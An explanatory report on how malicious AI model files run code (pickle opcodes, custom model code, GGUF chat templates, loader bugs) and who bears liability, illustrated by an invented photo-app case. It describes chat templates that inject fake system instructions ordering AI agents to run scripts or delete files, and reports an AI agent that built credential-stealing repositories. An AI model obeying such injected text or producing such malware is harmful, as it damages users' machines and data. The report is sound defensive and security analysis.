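# Malicious code in shared AI model files: how it runs, what safer formats change, and who is legally liable

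## What a model file contains and who handles it

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers and a description of the calculations to perform with them. Developers set the numbers by training the model. A computer works through examples, such as millions of labelled photographs, and adjusts the numbers until the model's answers are right often enough. These numbers are called weights, and they are stored in arrays called tensors. Training is expensive, so most developers download a model that someone else has trained, as a file or folder of files, from a public website. Some of these files can run a program on the computer that opens them. An attacker who hides harmful code in one can steal passwords, take over the machine or delete what is on it. Who legally has to pay for the damage depends a good deal on who did what to the file before it reached the person it harmed.

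### From memory to file and back

While a program uses a model, the weights sit in memory as part of a larger structure of objects that includes layers, settings and lists of labels. These objects are lost when the program stops, unless they are saved. Serialisation writes them to a file, and deserialisation reads the file and rebuilds them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that do this. The model author's program trains the model and saves it. The user's program, called the loader, rebuilds the model from the file, usually with the same software library, which the documentation names. Both programs must use the same file format.

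Kellas and colleagues tie a model format's security to how much the format can express. Safetensors, which the company Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only tensors and a short description of them. GGUF came a year later and suits people who run language models on their own computers. One GGUF file holds the weights, the settings and usually a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Pickle, the oldest of the three, is the serialisation format of Python, the main programming language for AI work. It can save nearly any Python object because a pickle file can name functions for the loader to call while rebuilding the object, but this also lets an attacker's file name a harmful function.

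Publishers seldom share a model's weights alone. The repository, the folder they put online, also holds settings, a documentation page called a model card and sometimes Python code. A model hub is a website where anyone can publish or download such repositories. Hugging Face runs the largest. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 3 million models on the hub and more than 200,000 companies among its users. Nvidia, the chip maker Huang heads, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The sale was still pending in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

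### Why code travels with the numbers

Most of the code in model repositories serves an ordinary purpose. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, point out that early neural networks used standard layers, which a settings file could describe completely. Newer models often contain parts that no library has yet, such as an unusual way of tracking word order. The model's developer then has to ship Python files, called custom model code, that tell the computer how to apply the weights. Otherwise, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. In Hugging Face's main library, users agree to run these files by turning on an option named "trust remote code". The files then run like any other program on the machine.

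Even the description of a model's calculations can do more than arithmetic. Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, treat a model as a graph of operations that the computer executes. In some formats, those operations can read files, write files and receive data over a network, which is enough to build malware. So far, this danger has appeared mostly in researchers' demonstrations. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack through two formats of this type, TensorFlow SavedModel and ONNX, whereas almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face at the time used pickle.

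A payload is any harmful code or instruction that an attacker places in a file. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) assume that a payload runs with the privileges of the process that loads the model. On a home computer, this generally means that it can read, change or delete whatever the user can, without any further break-in.

### From author to end user

Suppose a research group trains an image-recognition model and publishes it on a hub. The group knows more about the files than anyone who handles them later. It can inspect its own code, choose a format that cannot carry malicious code, and publish a fingerprint of each file so that others can detect changes, but it cannot guarantee that its account is secure. Siddiq and colleagues list the hijacking of a trusted author's account among their threat scenarios, along with tampering on the way to the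 user, for instance in a mirror or a local cache. They also note that careless authors publish insecure code without malicious intent.

The repackager handles the files next. This may be a hobbyist who converts them to another format, compresses the weights so that the model fits on a laptop, or fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. This work is useful, and many people never download the original. A careful repackager can compare the incoming files with the author's fingerprints and read any code among them. But the result is a new file with a new fingerprint, so nobody who receives it later can confirm by simple comparison that the weights changed only as the repackager describes. They would have to repeat the conversion themselves or trust the repackager's description.

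Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that a November 2026 scan of every public model repository on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The accounts presented all five as "uncensored" models, which answer requests other models refuse, and most carried the name of a well-known model family. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. "Victims" is too strong a word, since Düzgün also explains that the hub counts downloads, not people, and a download does not show that the payload ran.

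The hub sees every upload, the account behind it and that account's history. It can run a scanner, a tool that checks files for signs of malicious content, and it can take repositories down. But it receives thousands of new models a day, too many for staff to read. Some of the malicious files that scanners miss are crude. Ali and Case found a repository labeled as a Qwen2 language model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. The file opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the machine it ran on. The repository stayed up for three days without an alert from the hub's scanners and was downloaded 108 times.

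Removing a model from one hub can leave copies elsewhere. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but a file with the same fingerprint as one of them was still available from Ollama, another distributor of local models, and people who had already downloaded a copy still had it. Hubs can also be attacked themselves. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that intruders stole internal credentials from Hugging Face in July 2026, though the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

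An integrator is a firm that builds someone else's model into its product. It has more choice than any other party downstream of the hub. It can get the model from its original author instead of a repackager, insist on a safer format, read the custom code, try the model on an isolated machine, keep using the exact version it tested, and limit what the model can do in its product. Testing may miss a payload that waits for a particular date, input or type of computer, as Ali and Case concede of their own detection tool. A small firm may also have nobody who knows that a model file needs testing.

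The end user of an app usually cannot find out which model it contains, let alone who repackaged it. They can do little more than keep backups and refuse unnecessary permissions.

Everyone in this chain can easily assume that someone else has checked the file. Siddiq and colleagues describe users who rely on the hub's reputation and download counts, hubs that rely on contributors to publish safely, and contributors who rely on the hub to verify and isolate what they upload. Download counts are a poor guide to safety. A repository that posed as an OpenAI release, with a nearly word-for-word copy of the real model card, had 244,000 downloads before it was removed, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026). Claw Times reported that HiddenLayer, the security firm that exposed the repository, thought the count might be artificial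 and that most of the 667 accounts that had "liked" it were created automatically.

### What attackers want

An attacker can use a model file to target the computer of whoever opens it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes an attacker who crafts a file so that an ordinary loading function, on an ordinary machine with common AI software, runs the attacker's code. The file may come from a hub, an email or shared storage.

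An attacker can also change how the model behaves without attacking the computer that loads it. For example, someone might retrain a photo model so that it never recognises one particular face. The file then opens normally and contains no malicious code, but the model gives wrong answers. A format that stores only numbers protects the computer but does nothing about retrained weights. The rest of this report covers damage to computers and the data on them. It discusses altered behaviour only where that leads to such damage, as it can when software acts on the model's output without human approval.

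Ali and Case sort the possible aims of attacks on the computer into eight classes, including theft of sensitive information, remote control, tampering with the system, secret mining of cryptocurrency, and ransomware, which encrypts files until the owner pays. In spring 2026 they scanned 145,000 newly uploaded models from three hubs and confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. A model could count in more than one category. Thirty started programs or ran scripts that do not belong in a model, 14 made connections of the type used for remote control, four tampered with the system, one stole information, and one tried to raise its own privileges. None was ransomware. Ali and Case class only two of the 41 as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. By August the same tool had flagged 105 more, two of them real-world malware.

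Most of the live cases involve gaining access to computers or stealing data. A common payload is the reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer open a connection to the attacker, who can then type commands on it. One of the spring samples collected account lists and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords for other services, and sent them to outside servers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the program hidden in two of the GGUF models steals browser passwords, searches for cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency while the computer is idle.

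Attacks that only destroy data are rarer, probably because they earn the attacker nothing. But a payload that can start any program can also delete files, and so can a person with a reverse shell. Deleted files are also a simpler legal example than stolen passwords, because the loss is immediate and nobody has to trace how a thief used them.

### Strict and fault-based liability

Under strict liability, a supplier must compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the supplier was not careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two. Under fault-based liability, the injured person has to prove that the defendant caused the damage by acting carelessly or meaning to do harm. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and scalds its owner, a strict-liability claim can be based on the broken handle, while a fault-based claim needs evidence of what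 the manufacturer should have done but didn't. The difference matters for poisoned model files because the attacker is plainly at fault but often anonymous. The firms left to sue may have been about as careful as everyone else in their trade, which could make fault hard to prove.

### The photo-app case

An invented case illustrates the legal questions. A well-known laboratory publishes a popular model that processes pictures according to written requests. A stranger downloads it, plants a payload, and uploads the altered copy under a new name, free of charge, as a faster version of the original. Siddiq and colleagues call this a malicious fork. A hub hosts the copy and has received no complaint about it. A small firm finds it there and builds it into an app, which it sells to the public. The app sorts photographs on customers' own computers, and for that purpose it may move, rename and delete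 files. The firm's tests find nothing wrong because the payload is triggered by a date or phrase that the tests don't include. Some weeks later, it erases one customer's family photos and another customer's client files, and the stranger cannot be found. Some liability rules distinguish between private losses, like the first customer's, and professional losses, like the second's.

The case has three variants, which differ in where the payload sits and in what has to happen before it does any harm.

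If the payload is in a pickle file that holds the weights, it runs when the app opens the file, before the model processes any pictures. The customer only starts the app, while the firm chose to use a pickle file and open it with a loader that did not restrict which functions the file could call.

The weights can also be clean while the payload is in the custom model code beside them. That code runs only if someone agrees to trust it. Here, the firm's developer did so by switching the option on inside the app, and customers were never asked. Real attackers use this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model from November 2026 whose settings file directed the loader to Python files that stole credentials. These files ran before the loader had read any weights.

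In the chat-template variant, nothing in the download can access the disk by itself. Düzgün notes that the usual programs for running GGUF models process templates in a restricted engine without Python. The template can still add text to the model's input that the customer never sees. In three of the five real models, a message containing the words "What is" caused the template to insert a fake system instruction, which ordered any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. In the photo app, the inserted text is an order to delete everything the app can access. The model relays the order, and the app carries it out using the permission it already has for sorting pictures. If the firm had made the app ask before each deletion, the same file would have triggered a strange request on the screen, and a customer who read it would have lost nothing.

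## How opening a pickle file can run a program

In the first variant of the photo-app case, the payload runs as soon as the app opens the weights file, because a pickle file is itself a primitive program. Comments in the copy of Python's source code kept by Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, define a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine". This machine is part of Python. It reads a list of instructions, called opcodes, and carries out each one once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The list cannot contain loops or conditions. Each opcode is a single byte, such as the letter R, which calls a function, or a full stop, which ends the program.

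The machine keeps unfinished work on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. To rebuild a list of three labels, it puts an empty list on the stack, adds the labels above it, and moves them into the list. A second store, the memo, holds objects that the program will need again.

Most instructions do only this kind of assembly. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the exceptions into three groups. Import instructions fetch a callable (a function or class that Python can run) from the software already installed on the computer. Invocation instructions run it. Alteration instructions change an existing object, which may be outside the model.

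### A harmless example

A Python class can include a method named `__reduce__`, which describes how to rebuild objects of that class. The method usually returns a callable and the arguments to give it. This one returns Python's ordinary print function and a word:

```
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

When someone saves a Greeting object as a pickle, Python runs `__reduce__` on that person's computer and writes instructions for calling print with the word "hello". The file doesn't contain the Greeting class or the code of print. It refers to print by name, so whoever opens the file uses the copy of print on their own machine. Apart from bookkeeping for the format version and the memo, the file contains seven instructions.

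| Step | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text "builtins", the name of a Python module | "builtins" |
| 2 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text "print" | "builtins", "print" |
| 3 | STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both names, imports the function and puts it on the stack | the function print |
| 4 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text "hello" | the function print, "hello" |
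| 5 | TUPLE1 | Wraps the top item as a list of arguments | the function print, ("hello",) |
| 6 | REDUCE | Takes the arguments and the function, calls the function, keeps the result | None |
| 7 | STOP | Ends the program and returns the top item | empty |

The word appears on the screen at step 6, while the file is still loading. An app can check whether it has received a genuine model only after step 7, when the code has already run. A restricted loader can stop this at step 3 by refusing to import a callable that is not on its list.

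Print produces no result, so the loader returns None, Python's value for "nothing". A user who expected a model would notice, but real attackers can avoid this. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows the instructions of a malicious model file that starts with the same sequence but imports a function named exec instead of print. Exec runs any text it receives as a Python program, so it hardly matters that the pickle machine has no loops or conditions of its own. In this example, the text contains a command to delete everything on the disk. The instructions for the genuine model follow, so if the command did something less noticeable, the user would get a working model and no obvious sign of trouble.

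The harmful call can also happen after loading. The threat model used by Kellas and colleagues includes an attacker who replaces one of the model's methods with a reference to the payload, which runs when the app first calls that method.

### Why Python allows it

Legitimate models need the same instructions. Kellas and colleagues describe a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method names a function that reads weights from a file. As with the greeting, the pickle machine imports the function, collects its arguments and calls it. The format does not distinguish a function that reads weights from one that deletes photographs.

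Before version 2.3, Python called a function named in a pickle only if a programmer had marked it as safe. *3.14.6 Security*, a page of the manual for version 2.2, still advised against opening pickles of doubtful origin. Guido van Rossum (2003), the creator of Python, proposed dropping the checks in *new features for 2.3?*, a message to his fellow developers. He called it "insane" to open a pickle from an untrusted source.

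A few weeks later, *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), a formal proposal for changing the language, gave the reasons. Nobody had done the long code audit needed to show that the checks worked, and known bugs made them easy to get around. Van Rossum and Peters thought users were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting protection that nobody had examined. Python 2.3 replaced the checks with a warning. *PEP 307* also defines what `__reduce__` returns and specifies that opening the file calls the function with its arguments. The behaviour is therefore part of the format's published design rather than a bug for Python's developers to fix.

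Python's developers kept a setting that lets a program decide which callables a pickle may import, and restricted loaders use the same idea today. But the developers did not expect much demand for opening strangers' files, and they explained in a note added to the source code for version 2.3 that no use case justified a proper security analysis. Model hubs have since become a very large use case. A firm that opens a stranger's pickle file without restrictions is ignoring advice that is more than twenty years old. The current manual page for Python's *pickle* module still begins with a warning that the module is not secure and that loading a malicious file can execute arbitrary code.

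### Why machine learning adopted it

Pickle came with Python, and researchers could use it to save a whole model, including its unusual parts, and load it again with one command. This is not dangerous for people who reopen their own files. PyTorch, now the main library for building models, adopted pickle for its standard save function, and Kellas and colleagues think people still use the format because they are familiar with PyTorch.

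Many of the people who then began to exchange these files did not know about the warning. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes the flaw as widely known among security specialists but not in the broader machine-learning community. Users also cannot easily recognize a pickle file by its name, because PyTorch can pack pickle instructions inside a ZIP archive whose name may end in ".bin".

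Some documentation still recommends pickle for particular jobs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* gives the example of XGBoost, a library that builds models from decision trees. XGBoost's JSON format stores names and values as plain text and saves no executable code, but it omits some settings needed to resume training, so XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for that purpose.

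### What counts as executable content

Formats other than pickle can also make a computer do things the user did not choose. Executable content is any part of a model file that lets the file's author choose operations for the user's computer, if two conditions hold. First, at least one of the available operations can affect something outside the model's own calculations, such as a file, another program or a network connection. Second, the software that opens the file or runs the model carries out the operation while working as its developers intended.

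A settings file that gives the number of layers in a network does not meet the first condition, because its author only chooses between calculations. Altered weights do not meet it either, because they add no operations. A chat template does choose operations, but those operations only assemble text in the restricted engine that normally runs the template, so it is not executable content in this sense.

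Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a feature that clearly meets the definition. Its Lambda layers let developers use their own Python functions as layers of a model. The saved file can hold a function's compiled code, whereas a pickle file normally holds only its name. Siddiq and colleagues cite CVE-2024-3660, an entry on Lambda layers in a public catalogue of security flaws, as evidence that the danger extends beyond pickle. Since version 2.13, Keras has had a safe mode, on by default, that is meant to block this code. According to the documentation, turning it off can lead to arbitrary code execution. Because Lambda layers were supposed to run code, an entry in the catalogue does not prove that a loader has malfunctioned.

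TorchScript is a PyTorch format for models that have to run without the Python program that created them. Casey and colleagues identify TorchScript archives partly by a folder of code inside them, so whoever creates the file certainly chooses operations. How much those operations can do is less clear, because PyTorch runs the code in its own interpreter, not in ordinary Python. But both Casey and colleagues and Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript among the formats that let an attacker run code during loading, so it seems reasonable to count it as executable content.

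SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow library, also meets the definition, because some operations in its graph can access files and the network. Malicious code tends to run later than it does with pickle, since the computer may not perform these operations until the model processes its first input. In the photo app, the payload could run when the model processes the first picture. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* notes that TensorFlow's own developers describe the format as insecure for untrusted models.

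Researchers disagree about the security of ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. Casey and colleagues list it among the formats that let an attacker inject code. Kellas and colleagues say only that someone could abuse some of its operations in specific settings. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* considers arbitrary code execution unlikely, because an ONNX graph can only use a limited set of predefined operations. It also quotes the documentation of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, which calls ONNX the "most secure solution". Much of this disagreement may come from an optional feature that lets external libraries add operations to ONNX. What these operations can do depends on the library. An ordinary ONNX file that uses only the mathematical operations has no executable content, but one that relies on a powerful extension may have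 some if the user has installed that extension.

### When the loader has a bug

The second condition, that the software works as intended, separates these formats from loaders that run code by mistake. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* looks for such mistakes in two products with security features: Keras, which has a safe mode, and Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models. Both describe models in JSON, which many developers regard as harmless data. The paper reports six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted file run arbitrary code.

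One flaw in Keras let the description of a model's layers name an ordinary Python function where a layer belonged. Keras would import the function and run it, even with safe mode on. Version 3.9 fixed this by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules. The researchers then used Keras's own internal functions to switch safe mode off during loading, and Keras tightened its checks again. Skops sometimes checked one part of an entry and acted on another, so a user could approve a harmless-looking type while the loader ran something else. Version 0.12.0 of Skops fixed those mismatches.

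Users can fix a bug by installing a corrected version of the software. When a file format allows executable content, an update helps only if the developers change what the format or its loader permits, as Keras did when it introduced safe mode. Otherwise, users have to choose another format, restrict the loader or isolate the program that opens the file.

It can be hard to tell a bug from designed behavior. Keras still opens an older format, HDF5, in which Lambda layers could run any code by design. When a user opened such a file with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without a warning. The researchers reported this to Google's open-source security team, which declined to fix it, saying it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras team disagreed, accepted the report and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3. "Bug" seems the better word, because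 Keras failed to apply a protection the user had turned on, even though the format itself was working as designed.

### How much of the hub still uses pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of model formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, ending in March 2025. To focus on models people actually used, they included only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They identified formats by file extension. The number of qualifying repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661, and in the last measurement 44.9% contained at least one pickle model. They also found that 21% of models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

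Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month by then, up from 500 million two years earlier, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The number of repositories in the sample grew sevenfold over the same period, so the increase doesn't show that pickle was gaining ground. The total also overstates how often people opened a pickle file, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which many users may have loaded instead. The roughly 400 million monthly downloads of pickle-only repositories are a better guide to how many users had no safer copy to choose.

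Siddiq and colleagues report that only 6.6% of models had adopted safetensors, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers above. They cite their own results and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). Laufer and colleagues collected the labels attached to 1.86 million Hugging Face models, such as the licence, the language and the main software library, but did not count weights files. The 6.6% is probably the share of models with "safetensors" in the library field. Developers often enter a library such as Transformers there, whatever format the weights are in. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes Hugging Face models popular, records the library and the presence of safetensors as separate features.

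A rough calculation supports this reading. If 6.6% of 1.86 million models used safetensors, that would be about 123,000 models. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) puts the number at more than 700,000 in 2025, which would be nearly 38% of the same total. The two counts may come from different months, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

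The most useful count from 2026 is by Qin and colleagues, who examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They checked doubtful files instead of relying on file extensions alone, and found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 repositories, or 9.3% of the total. This share is not directly comparable with the 44.9% found a year earlier by Kellas and colleagues, who counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues left out everything published before July 2025. The newer result suggests that most new popular models come without pickle, but the most popular pickle-based file, published by OpenAI, was in a repository with 7.2 million downloads a month.

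Older repositories are changing slowly. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors and sends the new file to the repository's owner for approval. Anyone can request a conversion of a public model, but Casey and colleagues found that most developers ignored the proposals. Owners who do accept often keep the pickle file as well, so that older software can still open the model. A firm like the one in the photo-app case may find both versions in the same folder and has to make sure its loader opens the safetensors file.

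## Python code shipped beside the weights

In the second variant of the photo-app case, the weights are clean and the payload is in the custom model code beside them. Many well-known models come with custom code. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, shipped its R1 language model with a Python file that defines the model's settings. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* shows that a few lines of ordinary Python, which name R1 and switch on the option `trust_remote_code`, are enough to make the user's computer download and run that file.

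### How the loader finds the code

A model's settings file, usually called `config.json`, can contain an `auto_map` entry that lists which Python file in the repository defines each part of the model. If `trust_remote_code` is off, as it is by default, Transformers, Hugging Face's main library, should use only its own built-in code. If it is on, Transformers imports the files listed in `auto_map`, which runs the code in them.

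PyTorch Hub, a much smaller collection of models for the PyTorch library, works similarly. Its loader runs a file named `hubconf.py`, and the `trust_repo` option controls whether the user first gets a prompt asking if they trust the repository.

Neither option limits what the code can do after the user has agreed to run it. A restricted loader for pickle files can allow one function and refuse another, but these options accept or refuse the whole program. Storing the weights in safetensors does not help, because the Python files are separate and still run with the user's full privileges. A firm that checks only the format of the weights can therefore miss code that deletes files.

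### How common custom code is

Siddiq and colleagues looked for custom code on five hubs. They counted a repository if it had the "custom_code" label or contained a Python file with one of the names that loaders look for. OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, has its own loading library, so they included everything on it. They also recorded each hub's safeguards as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Who can publish | Malware scanning | Warnings about code |
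|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) | Anyone | Several scanners, on every upload | Banners and file labels on the website |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.20%) | Anyone, with optional moderation | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.65%) | Anyone | None documented | Only after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | Contributors, after review by the maintainers | None documented | None documented |
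| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | Anyone | None documented | A prompt before the code runs |

The total of about 46,000 repositories probably includes many duplicates. In 2024, OpenCSG introduced a feature that copies repositories from other hubs in bulk, and 3,863 of its custom-code repositories appeared that August. The percentages also give every repository equal weight, whether it is an abandoned experiment or DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show how many people run custom code.

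The number of new custom-code repositories on Hugging Face rose from fewer than a hundred a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Almost two-thirds of the hub's custom models generate text.

OpenMMLab is the only one of the five hubs where someone reads the code before publication, which is feasible with 16 repositories but not with two million. Hugging Face gives some organisations a "verified" badge, which confirms only their identity and does not mean that anyone has audited their code. None of the hubs fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer while a model loads.

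Hugging Face's scanners are also of limited use for Python code, because most of them were built for weights files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four such scanners on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in the Python code that runs during loading. Given the scanners' focus on weights, this is weak evidence that the code was safe.

### What the analysers flagged

Repositories often contain scripts that nobody runs any more. To leave these out, Siddiq and colleagues started from the files a loader opens first and traced which functions those files could call. This reachability analysis reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009. A Python program can decide what to import while it is running, so the analysis can miss some code, and they treat their results as a lower bound.

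They then used three static analysers, which look for weaknesses in code without running it. Of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, Bandit flagged 7.7%, CodeQL 5.2% and Semgrep 4.6%. Most of the findings were minor. 78% of Bandit's were assert statements, which stop a program when an assumption is false. Semgrep's findings were more serious and included 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialisation, mostly involving pickle, and about 500 uses of eval, a function that runs text as code.

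Two of the largest categories probably contain many false alarms. Bandit reported about 10,000 possible hard-coded passwords, and 98% of CodeQL's alerts were about unsafe ways of comparing secrets. Language-model code constantly handles "tokens", meaning small pieces of text, and an analyser that relies on variable names can easily mistake them for security tokens, which are a kind of password.

Even a correctly identified weakness is not evidence of malice. A weakness is a flaw that could let an attacker misuse someone else's code, and the programmer who wrote it may have been in a hurry. Malicious code also need not contain any weaknesses. A program that steals passwords might only read some files and send a web request, as many legitimate programs do.

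Siddiq and colleagues also searched for malware directly, using the tool YARA and 7,657 rules describing known suspicious patterns. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code matched at least one rule. But 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design, and the next most common rules detect references to virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Some malware checks for virtual machines because security researchers use them to study malware, but ordinary software has reasons to check too.

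The paper's results section describes the matches as indicators rather than clear evidence of malware, but its conclusion refers to "malicious code" that tries to evade analysis. The results section is more reliable, because the reported matches don't confirm that any repository was malicious.

### A credential stealer from an AI agent

JFrog, a software security firm, described a clear case of malice in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, published on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's account, JFrog had high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out attacks, built, uploaded and tested the malicious repositories. This copy of ARTEX ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

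The agent's first upload was the fake Llama model mentioned earlier. Besides the Python files that stole credentials, the repository had the same payload in two pickle files and a chat template written to break out of the restricted template engine. Current versions of PyTorch block those pickle files by default, and Transformers blocks the template attack. The Python files would have worked on a fully updated machine if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

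The payload first ran in a test on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload. It copied whatever secrets it found to a repository on Hugging Face, which let JFrog read the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. Sending stolen data to Hugging Face also makes the theft harder to notice, because a company that works with AI models expects traffic to the site. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let their model servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it.

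Five hours later, the same account published a second model, supposedly a version of Mistral, that had no weights. There was no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. By the end of the day, it had disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories: the two fake models, nine tests and two stores for stolen data. The stores were empty, and JFrog found no sign of an outside victim.

The case is therefore poor evidence of how much damage such code does in practice. But it shows that an attacker doesn't need a weights file, and that an AI agent can produce and revise malicious repositories within hours.

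### When the loader ignored a refusal

For about six months, some versions of Transformers could run an attacker's code even if the user had refused to run a repository's code by leaving `trust_remote_code` off. A crafted settings file could make the library download Python code from a repository of the attacker's choice and run it with the user's full privileges. The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), confirms that the flaw was in Transformers and bypassed the user's consent.

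Pluto Security, which found the flaw, explained its cause in *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*. Transformers can fetch kernels, small programs that speed up a model's calculations, from Hugging Face as Python packages. It also copied almost everything in a model's settings file into its own internal settings, including the setting that selected a kernel. A stranger who wrote a settings file could therefore choose a package, and Transformers would run it without checking the trust option. The flaw was a bug in the loader rather than a case of executable content working as designed.

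The sources disagree about who was exposed. MITRE lists every version before 5.3.0, and GitLab's *HuggingFace transformers vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the same range. Pluto Security limits the exposure to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2 on machines that also had an optional package named kernels. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto identified the change that introduced the problem in August 2025. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), a news report from June, also mentions the optional package.

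Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million of the kernels package. Pluto thinks the need for kernels concentrated the risk on valuable machines instead of reducing it, but it surely did both. Downloads don't match machines exactly, but the smaller number is a much better guide to how many could have been attacked. When the catalogue entry appeared in May, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

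Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto reported the flaw. Transformers now ignores the dangerous entry and requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside an official collection. But the release notes mentioned a "security vulnerability" only in a list of routine kernel changes, without a severity rating or any reference to `trust_remote_code`. Until the catalogue entry appeared 81 days later, even a careful firm had little reason to treat the update as urgent.

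Similar flaws affected Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate and edit images, like the one in the photo app. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could exploit any difference between what was checked and what was loaded. In one case, the check overlooked a file that the loader then ran. In another, the attacker could add code to the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the load. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the point where the code loads.

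Transformers had another, less serious problem. Some versions saved one type of Python file from a repository before asking for the user's consent, according to *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a note from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on the disk, and a later load that the user trusted might use it. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published the note on 1 September.

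### Whether turning the option on is informed consent

There is a reasonable case that it is, because the option stays off until someone deliberately turns it on, and its name describes what it does. A professional developer can also read the Python files first.

Some users do not understand what they are agreeing to when they turn on the two trust options. Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum for the options' names and analysed 612 relevant discussions. Some developers thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of a model, or did not know which files would run. The study doesn't show how common these mistakes are, because people who understand an option have less reason to post about it. The two researchers who selected the discussions also agreed only moderately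 on which were relevant.

Users often encounter the option when a model they want doesn't load, and turning it on may fix the problem. Instead of turning it on, some developers in the study edited the model's files by hand or asked for the design to be added to the official library, but both take time and skill. The sample code on Hugging Face's model pages has no warning about the option, so a user can copy a line that turns it on without learning what it does.

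Consent can also cover code added later. Unless the developer asks for a specific version of the repository, a later load can fetch new code from its owner or from someone who has hijacked the owner's account. Fixing the version prevents this for the files in the repository, but those files may download others. Bandit flagged as unsafe 3,803 places where custom code on Hugging Face fetched something from the hub.

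A developer who reads the code, pins the version and then turns the option on has made an informed decision, even if they miss a well-hidden payload, but someone who copies a line from a model page may not know they have agreed to run a stranger's program. It seems fair to expect more of a software firm than of a hobbyist, because the firm has or can hire someone who reads Python.

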